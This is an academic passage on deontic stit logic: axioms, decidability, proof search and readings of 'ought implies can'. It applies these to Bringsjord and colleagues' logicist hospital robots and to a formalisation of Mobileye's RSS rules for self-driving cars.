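Horty left probabilities out because he thinks they are often unavailable or meaningless. The belief-based ought avoids part of this objection, because its probabilities describe an agent's state of mind and don't need to match any real frequency. But it still assumes that the agent has a definite probability for everything that might matter, and McNamara's driver has no such probabilities.

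Bartha argues for a compromise that treats deontic logic as a rudimentary decision theory and adds obligations as more information becomes available. He would begin by adding probabilities only for chance devices, such as coins and dice, and for *mixed strategies*, in which an agent uses such a device to choose among actions. In the original gambling problem, the agent would then have a duty to bet if the chance of winning were above one half.

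Mixed strategies matter in games such as matching pennies, where two players, α and β, each show one side of a penny, and α wins a dollar from β if the sides match. Whichever side α chooses, α may lose a dollar. If α tosses the penny instead, α breaks even on average whatever β does.

For decisions that need more than this, Bartha uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's version of expected value. One first lists the possible states, which are combinations of factors that the agent's action can't influence, and gives each state a probability that is the same for every action. Within each state, one uses the chance of each outcome given the action. This avoids the problem with Newcomb's puzzle, because the contents of the box are part of the state.

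The thin layer is easy to accept, but it doesn't help with the harder cases. No chance device determines what the patient ate or what the other driver decides at the junction. These cases require either the agent's own probabilities or a further assumption, such as Bentzen's assumption that agents trust each other to avoid dominated actions. Expected act utilitarianism (EAU), a variant for robots that learn from rewards, takes its probabilities from a model of the robot's surroundings.

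### Intention and responsibility

Knowledge and belief help explain when we should excuse someone, but blame often also depends on what the person was trying to do. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) adds intentions to the logic and uses Broersen's classification of three kinds of responsibility. An agent is *causally* responsible for a result if they bring it about, *informationally* responsible if they do so knowingly, and *motivationally* responsible if they do so knowingly and intentionally.

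The anaesthetist in the film is only causally responsible for the patient's death. If she had known about the meal and gone ahead to keep the operating theatre on schedule, she would have been informationally responsible as well. If she had also wanted the patient to die, she would have been responsible in all three ways.

On Ramírez Abarca's account, an agent deserves blame only for failing to comply with an obligation, and praise only for complying with one. The anaesthetist broke an objective duty to withhold the anaesthetic, but she did what she ought to have done according to her beliefs, so whether she meets this condition for blame depends on which sense of "ought" we apply.

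## Axioms, machine proofs and the hospital robots example

One computes a dominance ought by drawing a model and comparing the actions in it. The result holds only for that model, but questions such as whether "ought" implies "can" concern every model, and there are infinitely many. With a sound and complete proof system, one can answer such questions from a finite list of axioms and rules, and a computer can check each proof line by line by comparing symbols. In 2005 and 2006, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed using such proofs to control robots, with Horty's logic as their main example.

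### Murakami's axioms

Murakami's *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (2004) gave a sound and complete axiom system for the logic of the dominance ought. Murakami groups the axioms by the operators they govern, and they can be written as follows.

| Axioms | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| The S5 laws for □ | What is settled is true, and whether something is settled is itself settled |
| The S5 laws for [α cstit: …] | What α sees to is true, and α's action fixes what α does and doesn't see to |
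| ⊙[α cstit: A → B] → (⊙[α cstit: A] → ⊙[α cstit: B]) | Axiom K for α's duties |
| □A → ([α cstit: A] ∧ ⊙[α cstit: A]) | α sees to whatever is settled, and ought to |
| ◇⊙[α cstit: A] → □⊙[α cstit: A] | α has the same duties on every history through the moment |
| □([α cstit: A] → [α cstit: B]) → (⊙[α cstit: A] → ⊙[α cstit: B]) | If α can't see to A without seeing to B, a duty to see to A brings a duty to see to B |
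| ⊙[α cstit: A] → ◇[α cstit: A] | α is able to see to whatever α ought to see to |
| ◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇[β cstit: B] → ◇([α cstit: A] ∧ [β cstit: B]), for different agents | Independence, with a similar axiom for each larger number of agents |
| α = β → ([α cstit: A] → [β cstit: A]) | Two names for the same agent are interchangeable |

The rules are those of standard deontic logic (SDL) with □ in place of ○, so every theorem is settled. Murakami also restricts the language so that ⊙ applies only to formulas about what an agent sees to, because duties make sense only in connection with action.

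The sixth axiom is stronger than ordinary inheritance because it applies whenever α cannot, at this moment, do A without doing B, even if B does not follow logically from A. If Schroeder's pilot ought to destroy the factory, the axiom therefore implies that he also ought to destroy the school.

The system needs no separate axiom against contradictory duties because the other axioms already rule them out. If α ought to see to A and to ¬A, then α ought to see to A ∧ ¬A, by K. The seventh axiom then implies that α is able to see to A ∧ ¬A, which is impossible because whatever an agent sees to is true.

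Murakami notes that the same axioms are complete whether histories have many values or only 0 and 1, and whether agents share one scale of value or each have their own. Bartha's objection to the single scale may matter for groups, but it therefore makes no difference to the logic of individual duties. The principle that two agents' duties never contradict each other still holds with separate scales, because its proof needs only independence.

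### Which questions a machine can settle

Murakami's proof that every consistent formula has a finite model also shows that the logic is decidable. One program could list all the proofs while another lists all the finite models. Every formula is either provable or false in some finite model, so one program will eventually find a proof or such a model.

Deciding whether a stit formula can be true may take a long time. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, report results by Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard for stit logic without obligations. With one agent, the problem is NP-complete, about as hard as the same problem for ordinary propositional logic. With several agents, it is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the length of the formula. Adding obligations can't make the problem easier, since the larger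 language contains all the formulas of the smaller one.

Groups are harder to handle than individuals. Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2008 that if stit logic has an operator for every group and there are at least three agents, it is undecidable and no finite list of axioms is complete for it. The simultaneous choices of three agents form a three-dimensional grid, and a group operator for two of them holds two coordinates fixed while the third varies. Formulas built from such operators can describe patterns in the grid, and no algorithm can determine for every such pattern whether it is possible. Murakami's axioms avoid the problem because they cover only individuals. A program that had to reason in general about what Ann and Ben ought to do as a pair, with other agents present, could not rely on a decision procedure.

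Adding time doesn't always make a logic undecidable. Rong and Ding prove that their discrete-time logic is decidable. They use filtration, which shrinks a model by merging points where each part of the formula being tested has the same truth value.

### A search that ends in a proof or a counterexample

Listing all proofs and all models is hopeless in practice. Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm starts instead from the formula in question, supposes that it is false somewhere, and works out what else would have to be the case. It uses the value-free models described earlier, in which each agent has at least one choice that contains only ideal worlds. The search for "ought implies can" goes like this:

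1. Suppose that α ought to see to p but is not able to.
2. α has at least one ideal world. Call it z.
3. α does not see to p at z, so the cell that contains z also contains a world u where p is false.
4. A cell with one ideal world contains only ideal worlds, so u is ideal.
5. Since α ought to see to p, p is true at every ideal world, including u. This contradicts step 3.

If every attempt to make the formula false ends in a contradiction, the record of those attempts is a proof of the formula. If there are no more consequences to derive and no contradiction has appeared, the record describes a model in which the formula is false.

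The hard part is making the search stop. Independence requires that any choice by one agent and any choice by another share a world, so the algorithm may have to add one. The new world can be combined with the old ones, which seems to require new worlds endlessly. Lyon and van Berkel apply this rule only to worlds that the rule did not introduce, and show that this is enough. They also stop extending a branch when a world repeats the formulas of an earlier world on the same branch. The underlying rules come from Lyon's thesis, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021).

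Lyon and van Berkel's example has two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other on a two-lane road in Britain. They avoid a collision if both keep left or both keep right. If avoiding a collision were all that mattered, neither cyclist would have a duty to choose a particular side, as with the drivers on the one-lane road. British traffic law imposes a duty to keep left, which the model represents by marking keeping left as each cyclist's ideal choice.

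A program with these rules and facts can check whether Jade has a certain duty, whether a choice she is considering complies with her duties, and whether she can still fulfil all of them together. When the answer is no, the counterexample shows why. Lyon and van Berkel concede that such methods may not suit decisions that must be made quickly. Model checking is a different task, which tests an obligation in one given model.

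### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

Philosophers have meant several things by "ought implies can" besides the version that the dominance ought obeys. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026) formalise ten versions in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, a paper that dates from 2020. They start from a weaker operator, written O_α A here, which means "it ought to be the case for α that A". The operator's ideal worlds may lie outside the present moment, so what is ideal for α may be out of everyone's reach.

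| If O_α A, then … | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | ¬O_α ¬A | α's duties are consistent |
| actual possibility | ◇A | A can still come true |
| ability | ◇[α cstit: A] | α has an action that guarantees A |
| violability | ◇¬A | A can still turn out false |
| refrainability | ◇[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]] | α can see to it that α doesn't see to A |
| opportunity | ◇A ∧ ◇¬A | A is still open |
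| ability and opportunity | ◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇¬A | α can guarantee A, and A isn't settled |
| control | ◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇[α cstit: ¬A] | α can guarantee A and can guarantee ¬A |
| normative possibility | O_α ◇A | it ought to be possible that A |
| normative ability | O_α ◇[α cstit: A] | α ought to be able to see to A |

It is logically possible for someone tied to a chair to open the window, but it isn't actually possible now. Actual possibility is still too weak a condition for duty, since an eclipse of the moon may well happen but nobody can have a duty to produce one.

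The dominance ought satisfies the first three readings and the last two. It fails the other five because, under it, agents ought to see to whatever is settled, and a settled truth can't turn out false. Van Berkel and Lyon obtain those five by restricting them to duties whose content can turn out false or, for control, to duties that the agent can guarantee to break. They admit that this restriction may look ad hoc. It makes violability and half of what control requires true by definition.

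Refrainability is meant to be stronger than violability, because it requires the violation to be up to the agent. In cstit, however, the two formulas are equivalent, because not seeing to A counts as refraining, as with the nurse and the rain. Replacing cstit with dstit gives a better formula, but it is equivalent to "ability and opportunity", by the principle that an agent can act exactly when it can refrain. Either way, there are at most nine different readings.

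van Berkel and Lyon also work out which readings commit one to others. Anyone who accepts ability must accept logical and actual possibility. Normative ability is independent of all three, so one can hold that people ought to be able to do their duty without holding that they are able to.

### Robots that act only on proofs

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, ask how people can know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield will behave ethically. They answer that the robot should perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans, and that it should perform every obligatory action, subject to ties and conflicts.

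First, human overseers choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture, and may contain rules for particular medical procedures. Logicians then translate the code into formulas. They add general truths, such as that "later than" is transitive, and local facts, such as the hospital's floor plan. A computer uses the logic's axioms and rules to search for proofs. If it can't reach a verdict, the robot suspends its action and humans take over the reasoning. Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, says human help is needed because machines are "such dim reasoners".

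The main argument for this approach is that a proof justifies more trust in a program than tests do. A program can pass every test and still fail the next time, while a proof covers all the cases that its premises describe. In the slides, Bringsjord concludes that logic is "our only hope", but the joint paper allows that some other approach might work.

A robot that must prove an action is permissible, and not just fail to prove it is forbidden, will be unable to do some harmless things if its code lists only duties and prohibitions. Such a code would not cover opening the curtains, for example, so the robot could not prove that it may open them and would have to leave them shut. Bringsjord and colleagues do say that a realistic code would classify every basic action as permissible, obligatory or forbidden, but for a hospital that code would be very long.

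*Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic* (2005), by Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello, encodes a natural deduction system for Horty's logic in Athena, Arkoudas's system for writing and checking proofs. People can read natural deduction proofs because they draw conclusions from suppositions, as mathematicians do. According to Lyon and van Berkel, the encoding allowed a computer to verify proofs, but the work did not provide a search that always terminates, automatic construction of explicit proofs, or an explanation of why a search had failed, all of which their own algorithm provides.

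### Two robots in intensive care

The example in the 2006 paper is set in 2020, in a hospital where robots do most of the work. Robot R₁ looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R₂ looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, who needs a very expensive drug. Each robot could do something harmful:

- **term:** R₁ ends its patient's life support without permission, so that the organs can save five people on waiting lists.
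- **delay:** R₂ delays the pain medication to save the hospital money.

Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four combinations with plus and minus signs rather than numbers, to avoid suggesting that the ranking has to be utilitarian.

| | R₂ gives the drug | R₂ delays it |
|---|---|---|
| **R₁ continues life support** | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| **R₁ ends life support** | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

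For each of four candidate codes, the overseers ask the system whether the best outcome follows. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R₁, and J* extends it to R₂. O is a common-sense code for R₂, and O* extends it to R₁. The third column shows which outcomes remain possible if the robots do what the code requires.

| Code | Duties | Outcomes if the robots comply | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
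| J | ⊙[R₁ cstit: term] | −! or −!! | no |
| O | ⊙[R₂ cstit: ¬delay] | +!! or −! | no |
| J* | ⊙[R₁ cstit: term] and ⊙[R₂ cstit: delay] | −!! | no |
| O* | ⊙[R₁ cstit: ¬term] and ⊙[R₂ cstit: ¬delay] | +!! | yes |

Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best outcome can be obtained only under O*. This overstates the result. "No" means only that the outcome doesn't follow from the code, so the best outcome may also come about under O if R₁ happens to continue life support.

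The example also makes little use of what is distinctive in Horty's theory. The codes stipulate the duties, and the ranking is used to choose between codes. If the ranking instead supplied the values in Horty's theory, each robot's harmful action would be worse whatever the other robot did. Not harming the patient would then be the dominant action for both robots, so the duties in O* would follow without any code, and J and J* would be false. The overseers therefore make most of their moral judgement in agreeing on the ranking, and little is left to settle by logic after that.

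### The assumption that makes the proof work

O* says what the robots ought to do, while the outcomes depend on what they do. To connect the two, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations:

⊙[α cstit: ⊙[α cstit: P]] → [α cstit: P]

In words, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to P, then it sees to P. They regard such an obligation as more demanding than an ordinary one. For example, you may have a duty to arrive at a meeting on time, but they consider the duty more severe if you ought to see to it that you have it.

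In Horty's semantics, however, every obligation is stringent:

1. Suppose α ought to see to P. Duties are the same on every history through the moment, so it is settled that α has this duty.
2. Agents ought to see to whatever is settled. So α ought to see to it that α ought to see to P.
3. Conversely, suppose α ought to see to it that α ought to see to P. Then α is able to do so, which means that on at least one history α ought to see to P.
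4. Since duties are the same on every history, α ought to see to P on all of them.

The double obligation is therefore equivalent to the single one, and the assumption amounts to ⊙[α cstit: P] → [α cstit: P], which means that the robots meet every obligation. This formula is not a theorem. Suppose R₁ can either continue life support or end it, and only continuing is optimal. On a history where R₁ ends life support, it has a duty to continue but doesn't.

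Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that the assumption has the same form as a familiar theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The closest match in Murakami's system is the fifth axiom, that if α has a duty on some history, α has it on every history. That axiom concerns which duties an agent has and implies nothing about what the agent does.

Adding the assumption as a new axiom would make "ought" mean the same as "settled". By rule, theorems are settled, so it would be settled that α fulfils every duty. If α ought to see to P, that duty is settled too, so it would be settled that α sees to P, and hence that P. Everything obligatory would therefore be settled, and everything settled is already obligatory. Under O*, R₁ would then have no action that ends life support, so no ethical code would be needed to stop it.

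One can also treat the assumption as a premise about a single history, on which the robots happen to comply. The proof shows that if the robots comply with O*, the best outcome results. This is correct and helps in comparing codes, but it doesn't answer the original question of how to know that the robots will comply. A controller that blocks every action not proved permissible might guarantee compliance, but somebody would have to verify the controller, and the proof about O* doesn't do that.

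A similar-looking principle is valid:

⊙[α cstit: (⊙[α cstit: P] → [α cstit: P])]

It means that α ought to see to it that, if α ought to see to P, α does see to P. If α has no duty to see to P, the conditional inside the brackets is true on every history. If α has the duty, every optimal action guarantees P, so the conditional is true throughout every optimal action. Under this principle, agents ought to fulfil their duties, but they can still fail to.

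If this principle replaces the assumption, O* no longer implies that the best outcome will occur. It does imply that the best outcome is possible, provided the link between the robots' actions and the outcomes is settled, because each robot can do what it ought to do and, by independence, they can all do so together.

### Three worries, and Asimov's first law

Bringsjord and colleagues end with three problems for their approach. One is that the humans working with the robots will sometimes break their own obligations. Their example is a version of Chisholm's paradox in which a surgeon ought to operate but doesn't. The two conditions they place on robots don't cover what to do once somebody has done wrong. Their assumption about stringent obligations makes this worse. It contradicts the fact that the surgeon doesn't operate, and from a contradiction a theorem prover can derive anything, including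 that every action is permissible. The same happens if R₁ itself malfunctions.

Speed is another problem, because more expressive logics are harder to reason with. Bringsjord and colleagues estimate that a code, its background axioms and the local facts would contain at most four million formulas, and say that programs in 2006 could already reason over that many fast enough. They planned to translate deontic logic into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and use the fast provers available for it. This is a reasonable answer for simple rules applied to many facts, but the complexity results suggest that a single complicated formula about several agents may be harder to reason with than a million simple ones.

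The remaining worry is that the method works only where people can formulate a code. Bringsjord and colleagues advise against deploying robots in life-or-death situations if ethicists and computer scientists can't state the governing principles in clear English. This is sensible, though it rules out using robots in many of the situations where people would most like help.

Even a code that is easy to state in English may be beyond Murakami's logic. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Bringsjord and colleagues say that it requires a formula of this kind, here with ⊙ and cstit:

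∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙[x cstit: ¬p]))

The general rule is that for every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p would injure y, then x ought to see to it that p is false. Murakami's logic cannot express this rule directly because it has names for particular agents but no quantifiers. In a hospital with two robots and two patients, one could write a separate rule for each pair, but nobody can list every injurious state of affairs.

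The formula has a further problem, which quantifiers don't solve. By "ought implies can", it is true only if each robot can prevent every injury to every human. If a patient can choose to injure himself at this moment, by independence no robot has an action that rules it out, so the formula is false. The ban on *causing* harm is the weaker ⊙[x cstit: ¬[x cstit: p]], which only requires the robot to avoid seeing to the injury. The rest of the law would need an added condition that the robot can prevent the injury.

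### A richer calculus

Bringsjord and his later collaborators, notably Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, moved on to the deontic cognitive event calculus. It has quantifiers, sorts its objects into types, and represents mental states as well as obligations and events. Researchers have used versions of it to formalise cases of acting against one's own moral principles and the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether someone understands that others can be mistaken.

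*Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* builds a layered architecture for robots on this calculus. It criticises systems whose only conditional is the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Such a system can't represent a claim about what would have happened if a robot had been more empathetic. Horty's logic has the same limitation, which caused a problem for Bartha's proposal about coins and monitors.

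First-order logic is already undecidable, so a prover for the richer language may search forever without finding either a proof or a counterexample. A robot that must prove an action permissible before acting therefore needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out. Doing nothing is the safe default for R₁, but it would leave R₂'s patient in pain.

*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* objects that even a perfect ethical reasoner depends on what perception supplies, and no choice of calculus answers this objection. R₁ may prove correctly that it must not end life support and still unplug the ventilator because it mistakes the cable for a lamp's.

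## Writing and checking traffic duties for self-driving cars

Bringsjord and colleagues invented the ethical codes for their hospital robots. Self-driving cars make a more realistic test because Mobileye, a developer of driving systems then owned by Intel, had already published rules for them, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of RSS into Horty's logic, first in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) and then in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021). The second paper also presents a program that checks whether a car has a given duty.

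### Mobileye's rules

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that test drives cannot show that a car is safe enough. Human driving causes about one death per million hours, and they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate this statistically, a car would have to drive some 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to its planning software. They propose to prove instead that the car follows a precise version of the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one's acts could harm others. Their version has five rules:

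1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. When changing lanes, don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait until others give you right of way instead of taking it.
4. Take extra care in places where you can't see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause another one.

No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident, on the assumption that other drivers stay within reasonable limits. For example, a car must keep far enough behind the one ahead to stop in time if that car brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. The minimum distance is

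d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second and a, b and B at 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The distance is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres. If the front car could stop dead, the last term would vanish and the distance would be 159 metres. More cautious assumptions thus slow the traffic down, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers.

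Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic of duties because temporal logic, the usual tool for specifying autonomous systems, can describe what a car does but not what it ought to do after breaking a rule. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* gives the example of a car behind a slower one, which can stay in its lane or overtake through the oncoming lane. Staying has the higher value on every history, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, getting back in has the higher value at the next moment, so it then ought to return to its lane within two steps. Nobody has to write a separate rule for this. The method also produces duties that nobody intended. If staying guarantees low energy use, the car ought to see to it that energy use is low, even if nobody considered energy when setting the values.

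### Rear-end collisions and cutting in

Let c mean that car α hits the car ahead. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider two translations of the rule against rear-end collisions:

- **Prevent:** ⊙[α cstit: ¬c]. α ought to see to it that there is no collision.
- **Refrain:** ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: c]]. α ought to see to it that it does not deliberately ensure one.

Once a collision is inevitable, α can no longer prevent it, so the duty to prevent it lapses. The duty to refrain remains but is trivial, because nobody sees to a settled collision in the dstit sense.

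The 2020 paper prefers the duty to refrain because, it argues, the duty to prevent would stay in force after becoming impossible to fulfil. That reason is mistaken, because every duty in Horty's logic lapses once it cannot be fulfilled. The 2021 article treats this lapse as an advantage because it automatically updates the car's objectives. In *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, Shea-Blymyer (2021) lists it among the logic's flaws, since people can reason about norms that nobody can meet. The lapse does little harm if a light bump is given a higher value than a heavy crash, because the car then still ought to brake.

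The choice of translation matters more when a collision is possible but not certain. Over a long journey, probably no action available now guarantees that α will never hit anyone. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that α would then keep violating the duty to prevent a collision, but by "ought implies can" it has no such duty. The duty to refrain still applies, but it only rules out actions that make a collision certain. Like McNamara's gunman, a car that follows two metres behind a truck at full speed complies with this duty, because the truck may not brake.

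RSS's assumptions about other drivers provide a better answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car will never hit the one ahead if it starts from a safe distance and brakes as required whenever the distance becomes unsafe, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. If the modeller leaves out the histories on which the front car does either, α can guarantee that there is no collision, and the duty to prevent one can hold. The modeller has to build these assumptions into the tree because the translation into DAU omits the equations of motion. It covers the part of the software that decides whether to change lanes or turn, not the part that steers.

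Let n stand for a careful cut-in, r for a reckless one, and G for "now and at every later moment". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write the rule for cutting in as ⊙[α cstit: G((n ∨ r) → ¬r)], meaning that any cut-in must be a careful one. The conditional inside is false exactly when r is true, so the formula reduces to ⊙[α cstit: G¬r], "never cut in recklessly". The hard part is deciding which cut-ins are reckless, which the formula does not specify. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague to formalise.

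### Right of way

Suppose several cars meet where their paths cross. Let p mean that α drives through and y that everyone else gives way to α. α takes the right of way if it drives through when somebody has not given way, so the obvious translation of the third rule is ⊙[α cstit: ¬(p ∧ ¬y)]. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that this goes wrong when α is skidding on a wet road and can't stop:

1. ¬(p ∧ ¬y) is equivalent to ¬p ∨ y, so every optimal action guarantees ¬p ∨ y.
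2. α will slide through whatever it does, so ¬p is false on every history.
3. Therefore y is true on every history in every optimal action.
4. So ⊙[α cstit: y] is true, and α ought to make everyone else give way.

This is unreasonable, since α has no control over the others. They replace the formula with ⊙[α cstit: G(¬g → ¬p)], where g means that α has right of way. They describe this as a more passive duty, to stay put if one lacks right of way. But ¬g → ¬p is equivalent to ¬p ∨ g, so the same four steps again give a skidding car an unreasonable duty, to see to it that it has right of way.

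The problem is milder than it looks, though, because the strange conclusion follows only if the rule must be true at every moment, including during a skid. By independence, α can't guarantee that other cars give way at the same moment, so α has no duty to make them do so unless their giving way is already settled. The skidding car's original duty has therefore lapsed too, like the duty to prevent an inevitable collision. A duty to refrain from taking the right of way would remain true in a skid, but it would also let a car barge into a junction as long as the others might still brake for it.

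A ban on taking the right of way has another gap, which is that all the cars can comply by waiting forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add that somebody must have right of way. No single car can see to this, so they make it a duty of the whole group:

⊙[Agents cstit: g_α ∨ g_β ∨ …]

As with the two drivers on the one-lane road, the group duty doesn't determine which car goes. The rule of giving way to the right settles most such cases, but not when four cars reach a crossroads at once.

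### Permission to drive assertively

RSS is also meant to prevent timid driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it over-cautious for a car to wait to change lanes until the gap is so large that nobody else would have to adjust, because this would block traffic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turn this remark into a sixth rule. They wrote it in 2020 as an obligation not to insist on waiting, then changed it in 2021 to a permission, so that a car may drive assertively but doesn't have to.

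They define permission as the absence of a contrary duty: P[α cstit: A] means ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A]. Let d mean that α does not proceed before it has right of way, and w that α wants to change lanes. The rule is then

P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: d]]/w)

In words, if α wants to change lanes, it has no duty to make sure that it waits for right of way.

This permission conflicts with the duty never to proceed without right of way. Suppose that at some moment α already wants to change lanes and could go without right of way. If α has the right-of-way duty, each of its optimal actions guarantees that it won't go without right of way. Setting aside the borderline case in which α moves off at the moment it gets right of way, each optimal action therefore guarantees d. Since d isn't settled, α sees to d in the dstit sense by every optimal action. It therefore has a duty to see to d, and the permission is false.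 The two rules are compatible only when α has to wait anyway, in which case the permission is of no use.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* includes a proposition meant to show how a car can have both duties. In its model, every optimal action contains a history on which the car goes without right of way, and the car avoids that history by choosing well later. But a dominance ought holds only if what it requires is true on every history in every optimal action, so the car in this model doesn't have the right-of-way duty. The 2021 article omits the proposition.

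The conflict seems to come from the translation, not from RSS itself. The formula equates waiting for a perfect gap with waiting for right of way. Mobileye says only that a car need not wait for a gap that leaves everyone else undisturbed, which is compatible with a duty to give way. A separate symbol for the perfect gap would remove the contradiction.

### Crashes between other cars

A car that follows RSS works out how much it may accelerate given each neighbouring car separately, then obeys the strictest limit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to imply that the car need not take crashes between two other cars into account. They object that a driver can be at fault for such a crash, for example by braking repeatedly until one following car runs into another, or by swerving across two lanes and startling another driver into a collision.

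Their formal argument uses the theorem that refraining from refraining from an action is the same as doing it. Let f mean that two other cars crash. They read [α dstit: f] as "α facilitates the crash". They say RSS allows α to refrain from refraining from facilitating the crash. By the theorem, RSS then allows α to facilitate it.

The theorem adds little, because if RSS has no rule against seeing to f, it already follows that α may see to f. A larger problem is that [α dstit: f] means α's action *guarantees* the crash, which a sudden swerve rarely does. The startled driver may brake in time, so the swerve includes histories without a crash, and α hasn't seen to the crash even on the history where it happens. Repeated braking likewise leads to a collision only if some driver further back is too close or too slow. The formula fits rarer cases, such as shoving one car into another. A duty to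 refrain from seeing to f would therefore permit both manoeuvres that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas complain about. The but-for test from the refined stit logic would express facilitation better, since there would have been no crash without the swerve.

It is also doubtful that Mobileye holds the position they attribute to it. In one of the two remarks they cite, Mobileye presents the pairwise method as a way to save computation and avoid contradictions. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Mobileye's stated goal is that a car should never be part of the cause of an accident.

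Still, the complaint has some merit. Under RSS, whichever of the two colliding cars failed to respond properly is responsible for the collision, so a third car that set it off by braking for no reason seems to bear no responsibility. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can reply that there would be no collisions if everyone responded properly, but self-driving cars will share the road with people who don't.

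### From an automaton to a duty

Checking whether a car has a duty requires a model of its choices. Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them, rather than as a tree of histories. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define a *stit automaton*, in which each transition is labeled with an action and a weight. One action may lead to several states, since the car doesn't control everything, but two different actions available in the same state may never lead to the same next state. This keeps histories that split by action separate when the automaton is unrolled into a tree.

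A further function turns the weights along a history into its value. One option is to take the lowest weight, so if the weights are seconds to collision, a history's value is the shortest time to collision along it. Other options are the long-run average and the discounted sum, in which later weights count for less. The car's duties in a state can depend on how it got there if the function takes the lowest weight, but not if it uses either of the others. For example, after a near miss at half a second, every continuation that is no worse has the value 0.5, so all the actions tie and the car loses its duty to keep a distance. The checking algorithm starts from the current state and so ignores the near miss, which gives a more sensible result but departs from Horty's fixed values for histories.

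Suppose a car is behind a slow truck and can hang back, tailgate or overtake. The weights are seconds to collision. Afterwards, the car stays in the state it has reached, with a weight of 10.

| Action | Possible results | Worst and best value |
|---|---|---|
| Hang back | another car pulls into the gap (4), or none does (6) | 4 to 6 |
| Tailgate | the truck brakes (1) or keeps going (2) | 1 to 2 |
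| Overtake | a car approaches (1) or the road is clear (8) | 1 to 8 |

To find out whether the car ought to see to it that A, the algorithm goes through four steps.

1. For each action, build a version of the automaton in which the car has to begin with that action and can then behave as before.
2. Find the worst and best values in each version. If the value is the lowest weight, it is enough to examine the histories that end by repeating a single loop, and there are only finitely many of these. For discounted sums, the program uses value iteration, a standard method for solving decision problems with many steps.
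3. Discard an action if the worst value of some other action is higher than its best. Hanging back is worth at least 4 and tailgating at most 2, so tailgating goes. Overtaking stays because it may be worth 8.
4. For each remaining action, use an ordinary model checker, a program that tests whether a temporal formula is true of an automaton, to see whether A is true on every history that begins with that action. The car has the duty if every remaining action passes.

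The car ought to see to it that it never tailgates, because this holds whether it hangs back or overtakes. It has no duty to stay in its lane, since overtaking takes it out of the lane. If overtaking on a clear road were worth 3 instead of 8, step 3 would discard overtaking as well, and the car would have a duty to stay in its lane.

The running time is of the order

2σ(|T| + c + |T| × 2^|A|)

where |T| is the number of states and transitions, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, c is the cost of finding the extreme values, and |A| is the length of the formula. Time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula. Size is still a problem when there are several cars, because their automata have to be multiplied together, and five cars with ten states each give 100,000 combinations.

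For conditional duties, the program unrolls the automaton far enough to check whether the condition is true, which takes time exponential in the number of steps. The published algorithm for this case seems to contain a mistake. When an action has several beginnings that satisfy the condition, it records the highest of their worst values as the action's worst value, but it should record the lowest.

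### Ties and other agents

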